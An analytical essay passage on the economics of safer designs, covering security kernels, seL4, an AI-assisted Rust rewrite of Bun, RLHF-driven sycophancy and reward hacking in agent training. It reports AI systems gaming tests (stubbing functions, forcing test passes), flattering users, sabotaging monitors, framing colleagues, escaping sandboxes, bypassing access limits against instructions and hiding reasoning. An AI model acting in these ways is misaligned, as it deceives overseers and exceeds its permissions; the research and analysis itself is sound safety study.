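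Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because of what Lipner called "an insufficient market". It was the last high-security evaluation a major vendor had under way. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix for the PC, in the mid-1980s, but then gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998. Of these, 15 were in the top three classes and only four in A1, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same product.

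Government agencies had said they needed such systems but bought few. One reason was a 1987 government rule, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Most vendors had their standard products evaluated at C2, so an agency could comply by buying roughly what it would have bought anyway, and the rule gave it no reason to buy a security kernel.

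The highly rated systems were also awkward to use. To stop malicious programs from leaking secrets, they blocked any program that had read Top Secret data from writing to anything that less-cleared people could read. This works for a model that runs on Top Secret data and prints a Top Secret report, but not for email, where an officer might read a Top Secret message and then want to answer an unclassified one. In a Navy experiment with military messages, a system based on these rules proved almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain programs, but each exemption weakened the guarantee that customers were paying for. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers, whom the Orange Book's drafters had counted on, did not want these controls.

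The evaluation process added to the risk. Evaluators and vendors disagreed about what the Orange Book's wording required, and vendors complained that evaluators invented requirements as they went along. The disputes Lipner described were mostly about the lower classes, but a company planning an A1 product had even more requirements to meet. A small verified kernel is also slow to change, because each new feature has to go through the same analysis, which competitors can skip.

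The kernel does well on the payoff test, because Digital had already built the alternative and dropped it when too few people would pay for it. It does less well on the known-alternative test. Designers had known about security kernels since 1972, but the labelled systems the government wanted did not let people work as they were used to. A kernel that only kept virtual machines apart, without labels, would have been closer to a like-for-like alternative. The project provides little evidence for the reversal test, because it never became a widely used product that attackers could try to break.

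When researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, products that had passed security evaluations fared no better than others, according to Lipner. Most of the evaluated products were ordinary systems with large trusted cores, so their failures show that evaluation didn't make such systems secure but provide little evidence about small kernels.

### What assurance still costs

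The seL4 kernel better shows how much difficulty remains when the builders put assurance first. It is a microkernel, which provides only the most basic functions of an operating system and leaves the rest to separate programs. An early draft of the Orange Book included a class above A1 that required formal verification down to the source code, but the final version discussed this only as a future possibility. In 2009 the seL4 team completed such a proof for a general-purpose kernel.

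According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. People wrote the proof and a computer checked it. The effort took about 25 person-years, from design to verification. About twelve of those went into verifying the kernel itself, and much of the rest went into research and tools that a second project could partly reuse.

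The proof shows that the code does what its specification requires in every possible situation. As seL4's *Verification* explains, this rules out whole classes of common programming errors without a separate proof for each. The team has since extended the proofs to the binary code that the processor runs and to the absence of information leaks. But such proofs assume that the hardware behaves as modeled, so an attack like Spectre can bypass them. They also don't cover bugs in the applications that run on top of the kernel.

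The team verified 7,500 lines in 25 person-years, or 300 lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying the 35 million lines of Windows 2000 would have taken almost 117,000 person-years. Counting only the 12 person-years spent on the kernel proof gives 56,000. Both figures are probably too low, because the parts of a large system interact and Windows wasn't written to be verified. Full proof was therefore feasible for a core designed to be small, but not for Windows. The two designs differ greatly in C(s, x), the cost of reaching a given level of security with a given design.

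The 25 person-years are a rough estimate of the intrinsic difficulty. The seL4 team had no old scanners to support and no competitor to beat to market, but the work was still slow and highly specialized.

### Who paid and who gained

Google pays for Android's switch to Rust and also receives many of the benefits, because its own engineers repair flaws, withdraw bad changes and review code. Phone owners benefit too, but Google would have had some reason to switch even if it cared only about its own costs. In the two-step model, the switch reduces losses and raises the builder's own return, so it can happen even when the builder bears only a small share k of the losses.

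Digital was in a worse position because it would have paid to develop the kernel and get it through evaluation, while the main benefit would have gone to customers with secrets to protect. It could recover its costs only if enough of them paid more for a less convenient machine.

The seL4 team avoided this problem because its funders were paying for research. Anyone can now use the kernel without sharing the cost of the original proof. OpenSSL has a similar free-rider problem, but seL4's funders paid for the proof before the kernel had any users.

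The projects also differed in when the benefits arrived. A new Android component in Rust works beside the old C++ code and is safer as soon as it ships, so Google could start small and stop if the results were poor. A security kernel offers a customer almost nothing until it is complete, has passed its evaluation and can run the customer's software. This delay may have mattered as much as the total cost, since few companies will spend years on a product whose potential buyers might change their minds before it is ready, as Digital's more or less did.

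### When rewriting gets cheaper

Google left old code in place partly because rewriting it would have been expensive. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how such projects usually overrun. A team expects the rewrite to take nine months, but other people keep adding functions to the original, and the team has to rewrite those too. If it is lucky, it finishes after 18 months, with new features frozen for the last two.

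In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) claims to have rewritten Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days. Bun had consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, requires the programmer to manage memory. Its developers tested every change for memory errors, but use-after-free crashes and memory leaks kept appearing. Sumner estimated that a rewrite by hand would take a small team a year, during which they couldn't fix bugs or add features.

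Instead he had many copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate the program file by file into Rust, keeping the original structure. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and up to 64 copies worked through them in parallel. Some copies began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty ones, and Sumner changed the instructions to stop this. He then used Bun's existing tests to find differences from the original, and on 14 May 2026 the tests passed on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor.

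This is one developer's account of his own project, and he has an interest in its success. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner, who works there, used an unreleased version of its model. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) checked this independently and found signs of an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of the tool. His finding supports the claim that the Rust version is in use, but not that it has fewer flaws.

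A literal translation also doesn't provide all of Rust's benefits. It still contains unsafe code, which Sumner planned to reduce gradually after the release. In one case the new code compiled cleanly but would have freed memory that a C library was still using. A copy of Claude reviewing the code caught the mistake, but Rust's compiler could not, because it doesn't check the C library's code.

If the account is broadly right, the cost of switching designs in the two-step model, which had seemed almost fixed, can fall sharply. In the invented example with designs A and B, the builder stayed with A because switching would have cost 50 and saved only 22. At a tenth of that cost, the builder would switch, even without a new law or a change in who bears the losses. Cheaper rewrites would also weaken Google's case for leaving old code alone, since even the smaller number of flaws in five-year-old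 code may then be worth removing.

Bun was an unusually good candidate, however. Its tests contain about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged against both versions. Many older programs have far fewer tests, or tests in the same language as the code. Their owners would first have to find out what the program is supposed to do, including any odd behaviour that customers rely on.

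## Chat assistants trained on human approval

Digital gave up on its security kernel because too few customers would pay for it. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI found that its customers preferred models trained with a method from alignment research. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for giving answers that people approve of. It can teach a model to follow instructions, but it can also teach a model to flatter, because people often approve of flattery too.

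### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. This makes it fluent but not especially good at following instructions. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it responded with three more story assignments. RLHF usually corrects this in three steps.

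1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
3. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a first score that is higher by 1 gives a 73% chance. Training fits the scores to people's choices, so if people prefer one kind of answer 60% of the time, the model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

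The third step can exaggerate a slight preference. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves away from its starting point, and a weight β sets the size of that penalty. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another by e^(gap/β). Suppose a model starts out flattering its users half the time, and people prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time. With β at 1, the trained model flatters 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10 to 1, or about 58 to 1, and it flatters 98% of the time. (The percentages are invented, but the formula is the standard one.)

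### From backflips to a product

Researchers had already tried learning from human ratings on simpler problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work for simulated robots and Atari games. They worried that hand-written scoring rules could lead to misalignment. A robot scored on cleaning a table, for example, might earn a high score without doing what its programmer wanted. Instead of writing a rule, they showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better.

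OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented this method as the work of OpenAI's safety team. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a scoring rule for backflips by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

The post also reported an early failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot had learned to satisfy evaluators who could judge only what the camera showed them. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

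Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

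Because the models were trained to win approval, these results alone can't show that they were better aligned in other ways. Results on more specific tests were mixed. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and it was no less biased.

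Ouyang and colleagues also reported an alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time given up to make a system aligned. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original next-word training back in removed most of the loss, though the model still lagged on a few tests. They wanted the tax to be low because a high one would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models. The two main training stages together used under 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3.

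In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying developers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credited the model to techniques from the company's alignment research. Customers were sending about half of their traffic through InstructGPT before it became the default, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*.

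Like Google's switch to Rust, the better design also benefited the company that adopted it, in this case by attracting customers. Lack of demand therefore can't be a general explanation for alignment problems.

Some people in the field think this success made the larger problem worse. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as another $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The reader attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. The opposing view was that RLHF mattered little commercially, since imitating good answers works nearly as well. Ouyang and colleagues' results are some evidence against that view, because their contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. But nobody knows how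 much less popular ChatGPT would have been without RLHF. If the reader is right, a method that made individual models easier to align also gave researchers less time before more capable ones arrived.

### Why approval favours flattery

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, especially through overly flattering or agreeable answers. Like the robot hand in front of the camera, a sycophantic assistant can get approval without doing the task well.

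Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that what people say they want from an assistant differs from what they reward. Asked in general, people want accuracy and honesty, but when they rate a particular answer, they reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially if the correction threatens their identity or status. Hiring professional raters doesn't solve this, because a rater who can't judge a legal argument or a medical explanation falls back on its length, fluency and confidence. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments, but InstructGPT had already shown a mild form of the problem. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the contractors had rewarded hedging and that the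 reward model had learned to do the same.

Part of this difficulty is intrinsic, because a developer that trains a model on human judgments will face it whatever its motives. But developers choose whose approval to use and how much weight to give it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

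OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A more detailed follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had combined several changes, partly to make better use of feedback, the model's memory of its users, and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

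A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. At first the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, so the candid answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Engineers then propose three changes, each moving another 10% of the weight to the thumbs signal. Any one of them alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so testing each change separately would not reveal a problem. With all three, the candid answer falls behind by 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery.

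OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the trial users had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

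After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it trains on. Even with these changes, the company would still train its models on users' approval.

The episode passes the known-alternative test, since OpenAI already had a version that did the same job and went back to it. The result of the payoff test is less clear. Neither account mentions revenue, and a thumbs-up is not a sale, but a company that depends on its users has an obvious reason to release the version they like. The result of the reversal test is encouraging but imprecise, because OpenAI withdrew all the changes at once, so the improvement can't be credited to removing the thumbs signal in particular. The first account also describes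 thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models, so they may have influenced the restored version too. Reversal was at least easy, because the update had been out for only four days and no older systems, such as scanners, depended on it.

### Training models to win an audience

OpenAI added approval to a mixture of other rewards. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested what happens when winning an audience is the only goal. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for political candidates, and post about news stories.

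In the sales task, a model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different personalities. Each customer explained what they thought and chose a pitch. One training method taught the model to imitate the pitches that won a majority. A second method also taught it to predict what the customers had thought. El and Zou then tested each trained model against its original version on products it hadn't seen, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The other two tasks worked the same way.

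The results below are for the second method. An even contest would give a win rate of 50%.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | Harm checked | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
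| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the trained model won more often and also misled more often, despite instructions to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though nothing in the product description supported that. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour rose in both models.

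The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the same messages. The starting rate was also low, so the 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

The two models also differed, and deception did not always rise with success. Qwen became more deceptive in sales while winning hardly any more customers, so the added deception seems to have helped it very little. On social media, Llama won more often with less disinformation. Training for approval carries a risk of deception, but the size of that risk depends on the model and the task.

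El and Zou checked whether the simulated customers resembled real ones. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated rate. This is good evidence that the descriptions had become more persuasive, but it covers only one model and one task. El and Zou also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human judgment, using only 20 messages for each kind of harm. They mostly agreed, but GPT-4o missed four out of ten cases of encouraging harmful behaviour. Twenty messages are too few to measure the rate of false alarms, which matters when the real rate of harm may be only 1 or 2%.

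The more important limit is that the simulated customers saw only the pitches and couldn't learn what the watch case was made of. A real customer can open the package, return the product and write an angry review. El and Zou acknowledged that real users might reduce the problem by penalizing fabrication. Their experiment is therefore a better guide to markets where buyers never find out the truth than to those where they do.

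### A race towards alignment

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has mostly helped, because pressure to release new models has also given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI system that holds long, realistic conversations with another model to try to provoke deception, sycophancy, sabotage and other faults, which a third model then scores. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that Petri had given the company its first alignment score to try to improve.

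According to Rinehart, these scores improved substantially over 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable. This is evidence against the level reading, on which more capable systems are harder to align however they are built. It is weaker evidence that competition was responsible, because Rinehart describes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an exception, and it was competing in the same market. He gives no separate figure for sycophancy, and his trend ends in 2025, so it doesn't establish how sycophantic 2026 models are.

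A theoretical result shows how competition could help even if no company's model is well aligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults models from several providers, each with its own aims. The result assumes that some weighted average of those aims is close to the user's, apart from a constant.

In their example, two drug companies each offer a doctor an AI adviser. Each adviser's objective is the patient's health plus 0.2 points if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug, so neither is well aligned. But if she always prescribes one drug or the other, the average of the two objectives is the patient's health plus 0.1, whichever she chooses. The added 0.1 doesn't affect which choice is best, so the two biases cancel.

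Suppose the doctor tests both advisers and uses the one that gives her better results. If both give poor advice, switching to good advice would serve the two companies' aims better on average, because the average of their aims moves with the patient's health. At least one company must be better off under good advice, so that company has a reason to offer it and win the doctor's business. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model.

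The argument fails if the providers share a bias. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average adds 0.1 points to each drug and none to leaving the patient alone, and no weighting of the two advisers removes this bias toward prescribing a drug. Flattery may be such a bias, since every company that sells to the public gains from being liked.

Collina and colleagues tested their assumption by making 100 versions of an AI judge, each with a reworded prompt, and found that a weighted average of them matched the intended judgments much better than any single version did. But rewording may well produce errors in different directions, while companies that all train on human approval may make the same errors. A second test, which used real opinion polls and answers from existing language models, also favoured the average. That result is more reassuring, but the test measured opinions on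 public questions, not the models' tendency to flatter.

The user in this model also has to work out how well each adviser would serve her, and people may fail to do that in a short trial of a flattering assistant.

### What buyers can observe

Much of the disagreement comes down to which parts of alignment a buyer can see.

| Part of alignment | How a buyer could find out | Likely effect of competition |
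|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Read the answer | Improves it |
| Not making up facts | Check the answer against another source | Improves it where people check |
| Not flattering the user | Ask the same question from opposite sides and compare | May make it worse |
| Behaving the same way when nobody is checking | Rely on a specialist audit | Little, unless audits influence sales |

InstructGPT's success came mainly from the first row of the table. A customer who asked for a story and got three more assignments could see at once that something was wrong and switch to another product. Buyers in the last row can't tell good products from bad ones, like people shopping for secure software in a market for lemons.

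A flattering assistant is in one way worse than a lemon, because a user who enjoys the flattery may prefer that assistant to a better one. She could detect the flattery by submitting the same essay once as her own and once as a rival's, but few people have a reason to test an assistant that has just praised them. The April 2025 update was so sycophantic that OpenAI recognized the problem within days, but a slightly sycophantic model might have kept getting good ratings.

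The person who pays for an assistant is also not always the one who uses it. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Such a business could see exactly how the model behaves and still choose one that serves its users badly.

Kazeev and Phan would measure accuracy and honesty against outside facts instead of ratings, for example by checking whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. But they accept that the market limits how strict a company can be, since users will stop using an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch.

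Audits like Petri's could help by revealing hidden faults before a sale. However, a company that trains its models to score well on an audit may only teach them to pass it, much as RLHF taught models to please raters. An outside auditor that keeps its tests secret would be harder to game. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has the same reason to look for a lenient one as software vendors had under the Common Criteria.

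## AI agents trained by reward on long tasks

One way to stop rewarding flattery is to replace people's ratings with automated checks. If the task is to write a program, the developer can run it against a set of tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how developers have used such checks to extend reinforcement learning (RL) to mathematics and coding. They use it to train agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and reading the results.

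An AI agent can't use persuasion to get a broken program through its tests, but it can write a program that passes them without doing what their author wanted. Getting a high score this way is called reward hacking. The survey attributes it to the score being only a simplified proxy for the developer's real aim.

### Why tests reward shortcuts

Automatic scoring is cheap because a computer can run the same tests on thousands of attempts without supervision, whereas training InstructGPT required people to rank its answers. The score also measures something close to what many customers will pay for, since a company with a bug in its software cares more about getting a working program than about having a pleasant conversation.

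Suppose the task is to write a program that identifies leap years, and the tests check 2000, 2023 and 2024. A correct program passes, but a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year also passes, although it gets 1900 wrong, as does one that contains only the three expected answers. All three get full marks, so the score does not steer training towards the correct one.

On a task this easy, the model will usually write the correct program anyway. On hard tasks the shortcut has a bigger advantage. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass only 10% of the time. In a simple version of RL, each round of training multiplies the odds of a shortcut by the ratio of the two pass rates, which here is ten. Shortcuts then grow from 1% of attempts to 9%, 50% and 91% in three rounds. If honest attempts passed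 95% of the time, three rounds would raise shortcuts only from 1% to about 1.2%. (Both cases are invented, and real training is messier.)

To remove the advantage, the tests have to catch shortcuts at least as often as honest attempts fail, which means 90% of shortcuts on the hard task but only 5% on the easy one. Developers can't avoid the problem by keeping to easy tasks, because a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. In the *Countdown-Code* (2026) experiments, models began to cheat when their real performance levelled off or started to fall, which fits this account.

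### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. It is more worrying than the bad programs that reward hacking produces, because customers would eventually notice those and complain.

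*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, March 2026) describes the experiment and replicates it. The model first learned that certain shortcuts existed, either from hints in its prompt or from extra training on invented articles about them. It then practised on coding tasks with three loopholes. A program could make every comparison with the expected answer come out true, stop with a success signal before the tests ran, or change the test report to record a pass. After this training, the researchers checked whether the model would, for example, disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Training on the invented articles alone had not made Anthropic's model more misaligned, which suggests that the cheating was the cause.

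Golechha and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's models or training tasks, so they used four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four learned to cheat in most settings, even though the prompt also told them not to. When only the invented articles described the loopholes, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows the share of misaligned responses from the Olmo models trained on the articles. The researchers ran the training twice for each model, with different random seeds.

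| Model and run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

The spread was real, but most of it came from one evaluation, and two runs of the same model gave very different rates. The smaller Olmo's increase is less certain than the larger model's, because a version trained with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned. In another set-up, which combined hints and articles, the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly *less* misaligned. Golechha and colleagues suggested that a model can simply memorize three loopholes, whereas a wider variety might teach it a general habit of seeking reward.

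*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later experiment with a wider variety of environments. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own RL environments where cheating was possible, each made up of a task, its tools and its scoring. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

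The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is the most useful part of the experiment, because the two started out identical. But all 80 environments were hackable, while only a minority would be in an ordinary training run. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cheating can cause serious misbehaviour than of how much misbehaviour it causes in practice. Anthropic doubts that cheating is the only cause.

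### A remedy that costs one sentence

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a small change to the training prompt could reduce the spread. In this method, called inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that works only on the test provided. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains that the model still learns the shortcut, but should learn to take it only on request. Since users don't make that request, they should rarely see the behaviour.

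The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on the smaller Olmo model, and it learned to cheat with all of them. The highest rates of monitor disruption and framing appeared with inoculation prompts, which were meant to reduce such behavior. However, the researchers trained only one model per prompt and considered the results unclear.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the behaviour can remain in the model. After inoculated training on insecure code, models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but telling them they were evil brought the misalignment back fairly easily. Even a prompt that mentioned writing code restored some of it.

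Another easy measure is to teach the model beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with being well behaved, so that cheating won't lead it to behave badly elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents with that message, and then on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. The documents did not prevent bad behavior from spreading beyond the coding problems. A general message seems to be less effective than an instruction attached to the task.

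Whether a difficulty is intrinsic depends on what was known at the time. There is little sign that developers knew about either the spread or this remedy much before 2025, so until then the difficulty seems to have been intrinsic, as it was with Spectre before 2018, even though a sentence in a prompt can help. If a developer now ignores a simple remedy that works on its models, the developer is creating the difficulty.

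Developers had known since at least 2017, from the robot hand in front of the camera, that models exploit loopholes in weak scoring. They also knew the alternative was to check each task carefully before training on it. The main obstacle was the time this takes.

### Tasks that nobody had time to check

Anthropic reports that it began building tools to catch reward hacking around the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model it had found to be prone to cheating only late in training. It also reports that by the spring of 2026 it was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated review flagged, and faulty environments arrived faster than staff could fix or remove them.

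In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks whose prompts mentioned no reviewer. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. The company changed the training environments and resumed training from an earlier copy of the model.

Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Golechha and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem from a different cause, the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Some models kept cheating while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. The evidence comes from only a few runs, but it suggests that a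 routine training setting can make cheating harder to see.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repairs. But some human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

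This case fits the known-alternative test well, because Anthropic could have produced environments more slowly and checked them first, as it later did. The payoff test is less clear, because the company described its pace but not the reasons for it, though competition is an obvious candidate. The evidence on the reversal test is mixed. Anthropic suspects that its investment in quality control prevented worse incidents, but a company's suspicion about its own work is weak evidence. The experiment with 80 flawed environments is stronger evidence, because it shows how the same kind of model can turn out without that quality control.

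### Persistence

Some trouble comes from persistence, a quality that customers want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their working environment. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way past the limits.

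In one case, OpenAI's staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results to a public website. Restrictions on outside access initially blocked the submission, but the model got past them after about an hour. Earlier models in the same position had given up on submitting.

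Persistence can help a model solve hard problems, but it can also help it get past security barriers. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, a model that tries once will almost certainly fail, while one that tries 200 times has roughly an 87% chance of solving it. The same is true of a security barrier that has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt. A model can therefore become much more likely to break out because it makes more attempts, even if it is no more willing to make each one. The developer has to teach it which obstacles are part of the problem and which are limits to respect, though both may look like an error message in the middle of a long task.

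OpenAI paused access to the model inside the company, then restored it for a limited group after several changes. The company built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. A new monitor examines the whole task, because a series of steps can lead to something no user would have approved even if each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity.

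In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, even though they had written in their reasoning that this was out of scope.

### Order, form or level

The evidence on agents helps separate the order, form and level readings of the claim about AI. If order were the main problem, doing the alignment work first should help a great deal. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this by training the smaller GPT-OSS model to follow a written constitution of five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then applied RL that rewarded breaking the rules, both to the models trained this way and to the original model. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained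 on the constitution learned to cheat too. The constitution training still had some benefit on written tasks that were unlike the RL environments.

A second experiment rewarded harmful answers whenever the request was written as a mathematics problem. Halfway through, the models with a constitution gave such answers 60% of the time and the original model 82%, but by the end the rates were about the same. The earlier training also made models more likely to argue that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The models with a constitution argued this way in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. Khursheed and colleagues also found that monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with a constitution.

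These rewards directly contradicted the constitution, which an ordinary developer would try to avoid, and the model was small. Other work that Khursheed and colleagues review found that some alignment training survives later RL. But early training doesn't reliably protect a model from rewards that contradict it.

The timing of alignment checks still matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4, released in 2025, was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. Such assessments don't obviously require the most capable models, so Anthropic could probably have started them sooner.

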